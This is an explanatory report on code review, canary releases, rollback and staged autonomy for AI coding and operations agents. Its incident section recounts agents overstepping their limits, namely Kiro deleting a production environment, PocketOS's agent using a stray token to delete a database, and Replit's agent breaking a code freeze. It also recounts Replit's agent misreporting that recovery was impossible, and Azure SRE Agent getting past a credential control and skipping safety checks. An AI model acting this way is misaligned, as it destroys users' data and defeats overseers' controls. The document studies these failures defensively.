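Studies of merged pull requests can show whether review misses more faults when an agent wrote the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired a mistake in an earlier one. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix, against 2.34% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents. Half of the fixes came in the first week, so a team should watch a change closely for at least that long.

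Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, measured how often merged changes were reverted within 90 days. Teams reverted 11.5% of human-written changes, 14.5% of those by the agent Devin and 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex. These differences may partly reflect the tasks people gave each agent, since a team that assigns only small, clear tasks will have less to revert.

The choice of method can also change whether agent-written code appears to be changed sooner than human-written code. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) compared how soon developers changed lines written by agents and by people, using 854,139 lines of code. For Devin, 15 of 22 ways of comparing code across repositories showed that its lines changed sooner. Only 3 did when the calculation allowed for lines in the same repository often changing together. They also applied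 five published methods to their own data, and each gave a different result after a single defensible adjustment.

These studies therefore don't show that agents' code is generally worse or better. Most of the pull requests also date from the first half of 2025, when agents were much weaker, and none of the studies counted outages. The studies do establish that a merge is weak evidence of quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) reached this conclusion from 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, some of which had introduced serious new problems. Larger changes introduced more of these problems, which is another reason to keep pull requests small.

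### A named owner and an approval for every change

At Anthropic, every pull request has a named human owner, every change needs an approval before it is merged, and all changes go through the same automated checks. The company has kept these requirements even though its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

A named owner has a reason to understand the change before it goes out. Vercel asks its engineers whether they would be comfortable owning an incident caused by the pull request. But naming an owner doesn't give that person more time. An engineer who owns 40 changes a day still has only 5 minutes for each, and may accept the responsibility without being able to fulfill it.

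Anthropic's rule also doesn't require the approval to come from a person. On the Claude Code team, a program sorts each change by risk, which determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it, though changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who may be the author. This practice is close to Google's position that people can't read everything.

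Wang reports that merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. There was no comparison group, and the models improved over the same months, so the new process may not account for all of the improvement. The total number of reverts may not have fallen, because twice as many changes at 60% of the old revert rate would mean 1.2 times as many reverts.

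When Meta considers a change low-risk, its RADAR system merges it automatically after safety checks, a risk score and an AI review, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, now lets an AI reviewer approve some of its maintainers' pull requests in a similar way.

### Risk tiers and emergency fixes

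Sorting changes by risk would let the shop spend its 200 minutes where they do the most good.

| Tier | Example | Changes a day | Who approves | Minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | New wording on a help page | 24 | The automated checks and a review agent | 0 |
| Medium | Library upgrade in the product reviews service | 12 | One engineer | 10 |
| High | Anything that affects checkout, logins or stored data | 4 | An engineer from the team that owns the service | 20 |

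This adds up to 120 minutes for the medium tier and 80 for the high tier. Each of the four riskiest changes gets as much attention as each change did before.

Tiered review works only if each change is put in the right tier. Size is a poor guide, because release 412 changed one line and broke 4% of purchases. AWS has published instructions that its operations agent uses to sort changes by what they affect. Changes to payments, logins, order processing and database structure are critical, and changes to configuration settings are high-risk. These instructions would have caught release 412, but they exempt library updates other than major versions, and a minor update can also contain a connection fault.

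The program that assigns the risk tier should check the changed files instead of relying on the author's description, since the author may be an agent that wrongly describes its change as harmless. Each week, an engineer can read a few randomly chosen changes rated low-risk to see whether any should have had a human reviewer.

Emergencies need a faster release process, because a fault that affects customers at 3 a.m. can't wait for the owning team to wake up. When Doyle switched off connection reuse, she changed production first and left the pull request for the morning. That was reasonable because the shop had run with the setting off for years and she could switch it back on within seconds. If the coding agent had instead written new code to patch the library that night, at least one other person should have read it before release, however urgent it was.

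The later review is easy to forget once the failures have stopped, so the emergency route should automatically open a ticket that names the reviewer and sets a deadline, such as the end of the next working day. If the review isn't done by then, the pipeline can hold the service's next ordinary release until it is. The pipeline shouldn't automatically undo the emergency change, because that could bring the fault back.

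### What a canary release can detect

A canary release limits the damage from defects that every reviewer missed. Suppose the shop had sent only 5% of checkout requests to release 412. The shop handles 10,000 requests in 20 minutes, so the new version would have received 500 of them. At a 4% failure rate, 20 would have failed, compared with 400 if all 10,000 had gone to the new version.

The 20 failures are also easy to notice, because 500 requests normally produce only one. The pipeline wouldn't have to wait for all 500 requests, though. In its staging example, Anthropic measures the error rate for five minutes after a release and rolls back if it is over 1%. For the shop's canary, five minutes would cover 125 requests, so two failures would exceed the limit. A version that fails on 4% of requests would trigger the rollback about 96% of the time, while a healthy version would trigger it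 by chance only about 3% of the time.

Smaller faults take longer to detect. If a release doubled the failure rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, the canary would produce two failures in 500 requests instead of one, and nobody could tell that difference from chance. After 10,000 requests, 40 failures instead of 20 would be fairly clear, but at 25 requests a minute this would take almost seven hours.

At noon, customers use the service so constantly that almost no connection stays idle long enough to fail. Release 412 might have passed a canary then and failed the following night, so the canary for the library upgrade, like the pilot, should run through a quiet period. Its results should also be compared with the old version's over the same minutes, so that a general database problem doesn't look like a fault in the release.

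Long canaries limit how many changes can be released in a day. If the shop released 40 changes a day one after another, each with a 20-minute canary, the canaries would take more than 13 hours. Releasing ten changes together would save time, but a failed canary wouldn't show which of the ten caused the failure. Google expects fixed waiting times to become a bottleneck and wants releases to speed up or slow down depending on how the system is doing. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say the company must invest in this, but they give no results yet.

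### Feature flags and Anthropic's release agent

Feature flags let engineers turn changes on and off separately, even when the changes were deployed together. The new code reaches every server switched off, and an engineer can then turn it on for employees, then for 5% of customers and finally for everyone. If one change causes a problem, the engineer can switch off its flag and leave the others in place. In an example from AWS, an update changes how an online shop calculates tax. The agent finds no flag around the new calculation and recommends adding one, then turning it on for internal test accounts first and 5% of traffic next.

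Changing a flag can cause an outage as well as end one. In another of AWS's examples, someone used a flag to cut a time limit from 2,000 milliseconds to 30 for all traffic at once. Requests began to fail because the services couldn't respond that quickly. AWS's agent traced the errors to the flag, and an engineer changed it back. Flags are often stored outside the code repository, where branch protection doesn't apply. A change to a flag that affects checkout needs the same approval and gradual release as a code change.

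Old flags also accumulate. Ten flags that are each on or off allow 1,024 combinations, and the team will have tested only a few. Each flag should have an owner and a removal date.

Malhotra, who built Anthropic's on-call agent, created a separate agent to operate the feature flags that control most of his team's deployments. It typically sends a small share of traffic to the new code, watches for problems and then raises or lowers the share by itself.

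Keeping this job away from the on-call agent is sensible, but the release agent runs with Malhotra's own permissions, which is a weakness because they may also let it approve and merge code. The company clearly knows how to avoid this, since the on-call agent has its own service account. Google forbids borrowing credentials this way. In Anthropic's own training lesson, each automated run acts under the agent's identity and a release manager authorises production releases. Anthropic doesn't say what Malhotra's permissions include or whether anything else limits the agent.

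At the shop, a release agent could have its own account that can change only the flags on a list. It could lower a flag's share at any time and raise it from 5% to 25% after a healthy hour, but would need the owner's approval to go further. A short script could handle the ordinary decisions, because comparing a failure rate with a limit doesn't require a language model. The agent would be more useful for noticing problems the script doesn't measure, such as a rise in customer complaints, and asking an engineer to investigate.

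### Rolling back after other changes have landed

On the night of the incident, returning from release 412 to 411 would have undone one change. Suppose instead that the fault had stayed hidden for three days and the shop had reached release 440. The 28 releases after 412 include a security patch for logins and a sales tax correction. Going back to 411 would stop the failed purchases but reopen the security hole and charge customers the wrong tax.

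After a bad change is merged, other changes may be merged on top of it. Google calls this the Intervening Pull Request Problem, and it gets worse as agents speed up development. Anthropic's 30,000 changes a day come to about 21 a minute, so ten minutes after a bad change there may be 200 others on top of it, although most will affect different programs.

The on-call engineer has three other ways to stop the harm. The quickest is to switch off the change's flag, if it has one. Without a flag, the engineer can revert just the faulty change and keep everything after it. This may fail if later code depends on that change, for instance if a new payment page calls a function that the revert would remove. The reverted version therefore has to pass the same checks as any other. The third way is to repair the fault with a new change, which engineers call fixing forward. Google wants agents to write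 such patches quickly.

A patch written during an outage is the riskiest of the three options because it puts untested code into a system that is already failing. It makes sense when there is no flag and no clean revert, or when a migration has changed the stored data so that the old code no longer works. Otherwise the engineer should first return the system to a state known to work and let the coding agent prepare the repair afterwards.

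Rollback is useful only if it works when it is needed. Anthropic recommends making it a single command, practising it regularly in staging and letting the agent run it in production without asking each time. Practising with an old version is especially useful. If the shop tries to go back five releases every Friday and finds that the old checkout code can't read the new customer table, it can fix the problem before it needs that rollback in an incident.

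## Cases in which changes escaped effective review

Reviews, canaries and rollbacks protect the shop only from changes that go through them. An *unreviewed change* is one that reaches production without effective examination by anyone or anything other than its author. AI agents have caused several such changes since 2025. The useful questions about each case are what the agent's task was, what rights it had, which review should have caught the change and why it didn't, what the damage was, and which control would have stopped it.

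Most of these agents were coding agents rather than operations agents, but the difference matters little here because nearly all of them had or found a way to change a live system.

### The Cost Explorer outage at AWS

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the AWS service that shows customers their spending, was interrupted in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the interruption in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, AWS's own coding agent, make some changes. The agent concluded that it was best to delete and recreate the environment.

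Deleting and rebuilding is a common way to repair a broken test system, which a tool like Terraform can recreate from its configuration files in minutes. In production, customers can't use the service until the rebuild is finished, and anything the files don't describe is lost.

Amazon disputed the report, and the two sides gave these answers.

| Question | The newspaper's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
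| What was the task? | To resolve an issue without an engineer's intervention | No answer |
| What rights did the agent have? | The same as the engineer's | The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Which review should have happened? | A second person's approval, which AWS normally requires | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Did the agent delete the environment? | Yes | Neither confirmed nor denied |
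| What was the damage? | A 13-hour interruption | A brief interruption to one service in one region, with no customer inquiries |
| What was the cause? | Engineers left the agent to work alone | Misconfigured access controls |
| Was there a second event? | Yes, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

Amazon called the report of a second AWS event "entirely false". The Decoder also quotes Amazon as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". That statement doesn't rule out an internal failure, and the public evidence doesn't establish whether one occurred.

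The two accounts of the December event are more compatible than the dispute suggests. The agent used an engineer's role, which had overly broad permissions, and no second person had to approve what it did. Either Kiro was using its default setting, in which case the engineer must have authorised the changes, or someone had configured it to act without asking. In both cases, the only human check came from the person who had set the agent to work.

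A role that couldn't delete the environment would have prevented this outage, whichever account of the outage is correct. Review by a second engineer would probably have prevented it too, if the request showed the deletion and named production as the target.

### Could any tool have caused it?

Amazon argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action, and an earlier AWS outage supports this. In February 2017, an engineer was investigating a slow billing system for S3, the company's storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the engineer was authorized and was following an established playbook, but entered part of a command incorrectly. The command removed many more servers than intended, and thousands of websites went down.

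People can cause this kind of outage without AI, but a misconfigured role is more dangerous when an agent uses it. An agent chooses its own steps, so any operation that its role allows may become part of its solution. An ordinary script can delete an environment only if someone has written the deletion into it, and an engineer may have an unnecessary permission for years without ever using it.

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test this, it would have to compare how often each kind of change causes an outage. Suppose engineers made 10,000 changes by hand and caused five outages, while agents made 500 changes and caused one. The agents' rate would be 0.2%, four times the engineers' 0.05%. But even if agents caused outages at the engineers' rate, 500 changes would have about a 22% chance of causing at least one. One or two incidents are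 too few to show whether agents are more dangerous than engineers, so Amazon's lack of evidence doesn't mean that they are equally safe.

AWS's response to the 2017 S3 outage is a better model because AWS changed the tool as well as blaming the mistyped command. ITPro's *AWS blames human error and S3's gargantuan scale for outage* (2017) reports that the tool now removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a system below its minimum capacity. Such a limit works equally well whether a tired engineer or an AI agent makes the mistake. For Cost Explorer, the equivalent would be a rule that nobody can delete an environment while customers are using it.

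After the December outage, Amazon introduced what it calls "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. The rule's wording suggests that the peer approves access rather than each destructive operation. An agent with two hours of approved access to Cost Explorer could still delete the environment in that time. Requiring approval for each destructive operation would have been more likely to prevent this outage, because the deletion would have appeared in the request.

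### The dispute over Amazon's shopping site

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week. One kept customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the Financial Times's report that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one incident involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

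If Amazon's account is right, restricting the agent's write access would have made no difference, because a person made the change. The engineer was responsible for reviewing the advice and could have caught the mistake by checking the wiki page. Showing a link to the page and the date of its last edit next to the advice would have made this easier. Amazon also acknowledges that its systems let the error affect more than it should have, and a canary release might have limited its impact.

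Accounts of the response also differ. NDTV, citing a report based on internal documents, describes a 90-day programme in which changes to 335 critical systems need two reviews. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Both accounts can be true if the two reviews apply to every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI.

### The deletion at PocketOS

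PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. The company's founder described what had happened the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was running in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it went like this:

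1. The agent was working on a routine task in staging when it found that a credential didn't match.
2. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
4. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He didn't know that it also worked for every other operation in Railway's programming interface (API), including deletion.
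5. The agent sent a single request, and Railway deleted the production volume.

The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer clients were still paying for the software but had no account in the restored database.

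The only expected check was that the agent would obey the project's rules and Cursor's built-in instructions, which both prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Nobody had planned a human review because the task was in staging, where mistakes are supposed to be harmless. The stray token let the agent reach production from staging, and the API required no confirmation.

A confirmation step would have to be one the agent couldn't complete. A prompt to type "DELETE" slows down a person who has picked the wrong volume, but an agent can type the word. Crane therefore wants confirmation through a separate channel, such as a text message or email.

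Afterwards, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had broken the rules it had been given. A model may misreport why it acted, so the request that Railway received is much better evidence than this reply, which many news reports treated as a confession. The reply does show that the agent had the rules in its context, so repeating them more forcefully might not have helped.

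### Where Railway's account differs

Railway's version agrees with Crane's on the main points but differs on two others, one of which is whether tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively had full rights. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that customers could already create tokens limited to one project or environment. He admits that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the token in this case gave access to the whole account.

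A token limited to staging would have protected the production database, but Crane needed one to manage his services' domains, presumably including those in production. The narrower project tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where an agent can act but not which operations it can perform, so one for PocketOS's production environment could probably still have deleted the volume. Crane asks for tokens limited in both ways, so that a domain token could only manage domains.

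The other difference concerns the backups. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disaster, and the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that by 30 April both Crane and Railway had confirmed that Railway had recovered the data. The recovery limited the permanent loss but came too late to help Saturday's customers.

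When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before destroying the data, which would have made the mistake easy to reverse. But a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway's own AI agent also held destructive changes until a user had reviewed them, but Cursor's agent bypassed that review by using the API directly.

This difference was a known feature of the product. Another customer had run into it eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asks for help recovering a volume deleted on 13 April. An employee replies that deletion through the API is permanent and that the 48-hour window applies only to the dashboard.

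Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the PocketOS deletion, announced the same 48-hour delay for the API. With this delay, Crane could have undone the deletion himself instead of waiting days for Railway to recover the data. The delay works regardless of which token an agent finds or why it uses it. An agent can still take a service offline, however, because deleting a volume still makes it unavailable.

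### The earlier case at Replit

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a service for building software by describing it in ordinary language, deleted a live database without needing to find a token. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business software community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with it. PocketOS had separated staging from production, but by Lemkin's account on SaaStr, the development and production versions of his app used the same database, which he hadn't realised. Every experiment the agent ran in development could therefore change live data.

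Lemkin had declared a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody may change anything. At most companies, a freeze is a setting in the release pipeline that rejects changes. Lemkin's consisted of instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent could still modify the database, so the freeze depended entirely on the model following those instructions. After some queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands and deleted 1,206 records of executives and nearly as many company profiles.

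An empty result can have several causes, none of which would have justified deleting anything. The agent should have stopped and asked Lemkin to look.

Replit's agent then made the recovery harder by saying that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The agent hadn't had access to Replit's documentation on backups. An engineer should therefore check recovery options in the documentation or with the hosting company, and should never give up on a restore just because the agent that caused the damage says it can't work.

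Replit's chief executive said that the deletion should never have been possible. Fortune (2025) reported that the company began to separate development and production databases automatically and started work on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Lemkin welcomed both measures but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze, because the agent could still make changes whenever the user left that mode.

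The separation is the more important fix. Replit now says its agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data only through a read-only copy. When a user publishes a new version, Replit flags database changes that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy of production, and applies the changes only after the user approves. These limits would have stopped the 2025 deletion even if the agent had ignored every instruction.

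The remaining risk is that users make a mistake when approving a change. Replit warns that users who rename a column must confirm that it is a rename, or the data will be dropped. Many of Replit's customers have never designed a database and may not understand the question. The temporary copy helps them more than a warning because they can open the app and see whether their customers' names are still there.

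### Two failures in Microsoft's own agent

The agents at PocketOS and Replit ignored written rules. In two of the failures already mentioned, Azure SRE Agent got past technical controls that Microsoft had built around it, with no attacker involved.

In the first case, which was a test, the agent's GitHub token expired while the agent was preparing a pull request. The agent rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it.

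The researcher's login could easily have been mistaken for an approval. With this kind of login, a program generally acts for the person who signed in, within the permissions it requested. The agent could therefore have gained some of the researcher's rights as well as a credential it wasn't supposed to hold. Microsoft reports no damage and has since moved both the login mechanism and the credentials out of the agent's reach.

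A company can also teach its engineers to expect login requests only through one official page. That would give the researcher a reason to refuse, but it wouldn't replace the technical fix.

In the second failure, the agent shut down a virtual machine after completing only three of the five safety checks. The logging service had become unavailable, and the agent relied on its memory of a similar case instead of completing the other two.

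The way a team writes its rule can determine what happens in this situation. Suppose all three completed checks had passed.

| Rule | Passed | Failed | Missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if any check fails | 3 | 0 | 2 | The machine shuts down |
| Proceed only if all five checks pass | 3 | 0 | 2 | The machine keeps running |

The two rules sound alike and differ only when evidence from any of the five checks is missing. This often happens during an incident because the fault that caused it may also have disabled the monitoring. The second rule should be part of the program that executes the shutdown. If it is only an instruction, the agent can substitute a memory for a missing check, as it did here.

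The shutdown also bypassed the approval policy. Microsoft now asks whether an agent can avoid the intended control by using another tool or route to produce the same effect. The agent in the PocketOS deletion could, because deleting through the API avoided the dashboard's 48-hour delay.

### Causes and warning signs

Published cases are a poor sample of what agents do. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, partly because a deletion in nine seconds makes a good story. The Cost Explorer outage became public because employees spoke to a newspaper, and The Stack notes that AWS publishes only about one full account of an outage a year. Microsoft chose which of its failures to describe. Companies have little reason to report mistakes that an engineer noticed in time, or the thousands of changes that went well. The cases can therefore show how a change gets past review, but not how often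 this happens or which cause is most common.

These cases probably also underrepresent approval without reading, because it leaves a record that looks like a proper review. The case at Amazon's shopping site comes closest, although the engineer there accepted advice rather than approving an agent's change. Survey results suggest that the problem is widespread and that distrust alone doesn't make people check. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells tools for checking code. In it, 96% didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to the code repository. Some of the unchecked code may have been reviewed later.

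Calling an agent a colleague may make reviewers less careful. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a study in which managers were less likely to review documents carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced them. A request for approval that looks like a message from a trusted teammate could have the same effect on an engineer.

A team can look for each cause before it leads to an accident. The figures in the table are invented.

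| Cause | Where it appeared | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited rights | Cost Explorer, by the newspaper's account | The agent can do more when a senior engineer starts it than when a junior one does, and the audit log shows the engineer's name beside the agent's commands |
| Stray credentials | PocketOS | A search of the files the agent can read finds a token that still works, or the hosting company's log shows a token for managing domains being used for something else |
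| A second path around the gate | Railway's API and Microsoft's virtual machine | The audit log lists 60 production changes in a month, but only 57 of them match an approval |
| Missing evidence treated as permission | Microsoft's virtual machine and Replit's empty queries | In a test with the log source switched off, the agent still acts instead of stopping |
| Approval without reading | Possibly Amazon's shopping site | Engineers approve requests within seconds, without opening the evidence, and accept a harmless test request that names the wrong server |

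## Deciding whether the agent should get more authority

An agent that shows none of these warning signs may still not be ready to act alone. The shop's agent has to ask before it changes anything, so at night the failures continue until Doyle answers her phone. Permission to make any repair to checkout would remove that delay, but it would also cover actions that nobody has seen the agent take. Adding permissions one type of action at a time is safer.

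A good first candidate is restoring the previous value of a checkout setting that someone changed within the last hour. This would have covered release 412, and an engineer can reverse the agent's change by putting the newer value back. Settings that affect payments, logins or stored data don't qualify. A script enforces these limits, so the agent can't exceed them.

### Four stages

| Stage | What the agent does | What the team compares |
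|---|---|---|
| Replay | Investigates past incidents from saved data | Its proposal with the change that fixed the incident |
| Silent run | Investigates live alerts, while engineers work without seeing its answers | Its proposal with the engineers' decision |
| Proposal | Asks for approval, then acts | Its proposal with the engineer's answer and the result |
| Acting alone | Restores the setting and notifies the engineer | The result with what an engineer would have done |

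Tolkachev, in *Your Alert Triage Doesn't Need an Autonomous Agent*, suggests replaying the last quarter's serious alerts and counting two errors separately: proposed causes that the agent's own data would have ruled out, and values that the model invented. The saved data for each replay has to end at the moment of the alert, or the agent could find the answer in the incident's chat channel or its own later notes. The test set also needs harmless alerts and incidents in which restoring a setting would have been wrong. Otherwise, an agent that always blames the latest change would score well.

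A replay can't show what would have happened if the agent had done something the engineers didn't. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, had this problem when they tested two controls that refuse an agent's risky commands and let it try again. They couldn't tell from a log of 7,200 earlier runs whether either control was safe enough, because the log contained no refusals. They then reran only the blocked cases from saved copies of the system. This led to the same decisions as a live test and took half as many calls to the agent. The shop can similarly try the agent's unusual proposals on a test copy of checkout.

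In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) recommends a quick version of the silent run. A team picks its noisiest alert, has the agent post its findings before any engineer looks, and counts how often over two weeks the engineers reached a conclusion the agent hadn't. This is easy to set up, but engineers who read the agent's answer first will tend to agree with it. Also, an alert that everyone dismisses unread is nearly always harmless, so an agent that called everything a false alarm would score well. The team should hide the agent's answers until the engineers have recorded their own, and include alerts that are sometimes real.

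### How Google tests its agents

The hard part of Google's nightly tests is getting enough reliable answers to compare with the agents' proposals. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe three grades of answer. Automatic rules produce the bronze answers, some of which are wrong. Human experts verify the gold answers. A program also produces the silver answers, but Google has calibrated them against the gold set. Experts keep checking varied samples of incidents, which shows how much the automatic answers distort the scores.

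Suppose 90 of an agent's 100 proposals match the automatic answers. If experts find that 9 of those 90 were wrong and 2 of the other 10 were right, the agent's true score is 83%.

A model grades the agent's reasoning and tool use against expert investigations, while a fixed program checks the final proposal for an exact match. For the checkout incident, "undo the recent change" would fail, while "set connection reuse to off in the checkout service" would pass. In one example, after AI Operator got an incident wrong, the grading model wrote a critique and filed a bug with a plan for improving the agent.

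Google measures *precision*, the share of the agent's proposals that were right, and *recall*, how often the agent proposed a certain action when an incident needed it. If 15 incidents called for restoring a setting and the agent proposed this ten times, nine of them correctly, its precision is 90% and its recall is 60%. Precision matters more when deciding whether to let the agent act alone, because Doyle would handle the six missed incidents as she does now, but the one wrong proposal would have changed production.

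Exact matching can reject a good alternative, such as rolling back the whole of release 412, which would also have stopped the failures. A more serious weakness is that some gold answers come from engineers who accept the system's suggestion about what fixed an incident. A tired engineer may accept a wrong suggestion, and agents will then score well on the tests for repeating it. The shop could ask a second engineer to work out a few of the answers each month without seeing the suggestions.

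Google lets an agent act alone only in well-defined situations, and only after sustained, statistically significant success on the gold set. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say how many successes that takes, but readers can calculate a minimum.

### How many clean trials are enough

An agent that does harm almost one time in ten could get through 30 trials without doing any. If the agent does harm in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When this chance is below 5%, a clean record lets the team rule out a harm rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence. For 30 trials the borderline rate is 9.5%, because 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same rate.

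Of the shop's 20 real incidents a month, suppose five call for restoring a recent setting.

| Clean trials | Highest rate of harm they leave possible | Time the shop needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2 months |
| 30 | 9.5% | 6 months |
| 100 | 3.0% | 20 months |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 years |

If one action in the trials is harmful, the shop would need about 470 trials instead of 300 to show that the rate of harmful actions is below 1%. Even at a 1% rate, 60 unattended actions a year would carry a 45% chance of at least one harmful action.

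*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) describes ten clean approvals as a common rule for trusting an agent. Taneja and Weber, who work for a company that makes software for checking agents' actions, recommend that each organisation first decide how much risk it accepts and calculate the number of trials from that. In their own system, 13 of 33 types of action never become automatic, however clean the record, because they are too severe.

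Microsoft advises customers to watch Azure SRE Agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then let it act alone on the triggers whose proposals they consistently approve. In four weeks, the shop would see about five proposals to restore a setting. Even if none of them caused harm, the true harm rate could be as high as 45%. A company with ten such proposals a day would see 280, and if none caused harm, that upper limit would fall to about 1.1%. A team therefore needs to know how many trials a waiting period contains as well as how long it lasts. Microsoft also recommends keeping production incidents in Review mode, which makes its advice safer, but a customer who follows only the two-to-four-week guideline could give the agent far too much freedom.

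### What a clean record leaves out

Consistent approval doesn't prove that the agent's proposals were right, because engineers may have approved them without reading them or corrected them first. The team should count a trial as a success only if the original proposal was right and the change worked, and should count every proposal an engineer rejected for good reason as a failure. It should also avoid giving repeated cases too much weight. If one faulty script breaks the same setting 30 times in a week and the agent fixes it each time, the agent has solved only one problem, which is little evidence that it can handle others.

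The damage a wrong action could do matters as much as how often the agent is wrong. Suppose the agent saves 15 minutes and prevents 285 failed requests each time it correctly acts without waiting for Doyle, but a wrong action takes checkout down completely, so 500 requests fail every minute.

- If the script reverses a wrong action after five minutes, the mistake costs 2,500 requests. The agent then does more good than harm as long as it is wrong less than about 10% of the time, and 28 clean trials are enough to show that.
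- If the repair takes six hours, the mistake costs 180,000 requests. The agent can then be wrong only about once in 630 actions, and the shop would need about 1,900 clean trials.

The shop will therefore gain more from making wrong actions quick to reverse than from waiting for more trials. Microsoft similarly argues that better models will make mistakes rarer but won't reduce the damage when one happens.

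Replacing the model also weakens the old evidence. During the five years the shop needs for 300 trials, its supplier will probably replace the model several times. Zhao and colleagues point out that a new model changes the agent, so the old log shows the outcome only for cases in which the new model acts as the old one did. For the rest, the team needs similar cases from the log, new runs or a cautious estimate. A supplier may also change the model without changing its name. The shop should keep its replay set, including every incident that an earlier version got wrong, and run it again after each change to the model, its instructions or its tools.

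### Withdrawing the right

In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026), who works on networking at Microsoft's Azure, describes an agent system for network faults that can also automatically lose the right to act alone. The system tracks how often the agent resolves incidents correctly, how long it takes, how often it acts unnecessarily, and how often engineers overrule it or its changes have to be rolled back. The agent must meet the thresholds on all these measures for a minimum period before it gains authority over a category of incidents. It loses that authority if failures in the category rise too far, and if failures rise in every category, the whole system can fall back to only giving advice.

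Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults alone and act unnecessarily in under 5% of cases, none of which affected customers. The evaluation doesn't give the number of incidents, so readers can't tell how firmly these figures rule out a rare disaster. But the design is sound, because an agent that has trouble with one type of fault keeps its permissions for other types.

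The shop's script could go back to asking for approval when any of these things happens:

- The agent restores a setting wrongly, or an engineer has to reverse its change.
- Someone changes the model, its instructions or its tools.
- A data source that the agent relies on stops reporting.
- The service changes enough to make old trials irrelevant, as when checkout moves to the new library.

The team can withdraw the right quickly because doing so only adds some approvals. Restoring it should require a fresh replay and an engineer's decision.

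### Whether agents should be the first responders

Tane goes much further, arguing that agents should respond to every alert, fix what they can, and page a person only when they are stuck. He reasons that alert limits, runbooks and on-call rotations all exist to ration human attention, and that agents have made this rationing unnecessary. He has an interest in this conclusion because he is building a company around it.

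He is right about why teams keep alerts rare. Google, for example, sets a limit of two events per shift. An agent could look into a slight rise in response times that would never justify waking anyone. But more checks mean more false findings, and people have to review the ones the agent escalates. He also argues that engineers now write code faster than they can repair it, which fits the growth in changes at companies like Anthropic. Anthropic's agent already decides which alerts need a page.

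The weakest assumption is that an agent will detect when it is stuck and page someone. In the diagnosis studies, agents often settled on a wrong cause and reported it with confidence. Azure SRE Agent didn't stop when two of its five safety checks were missing.

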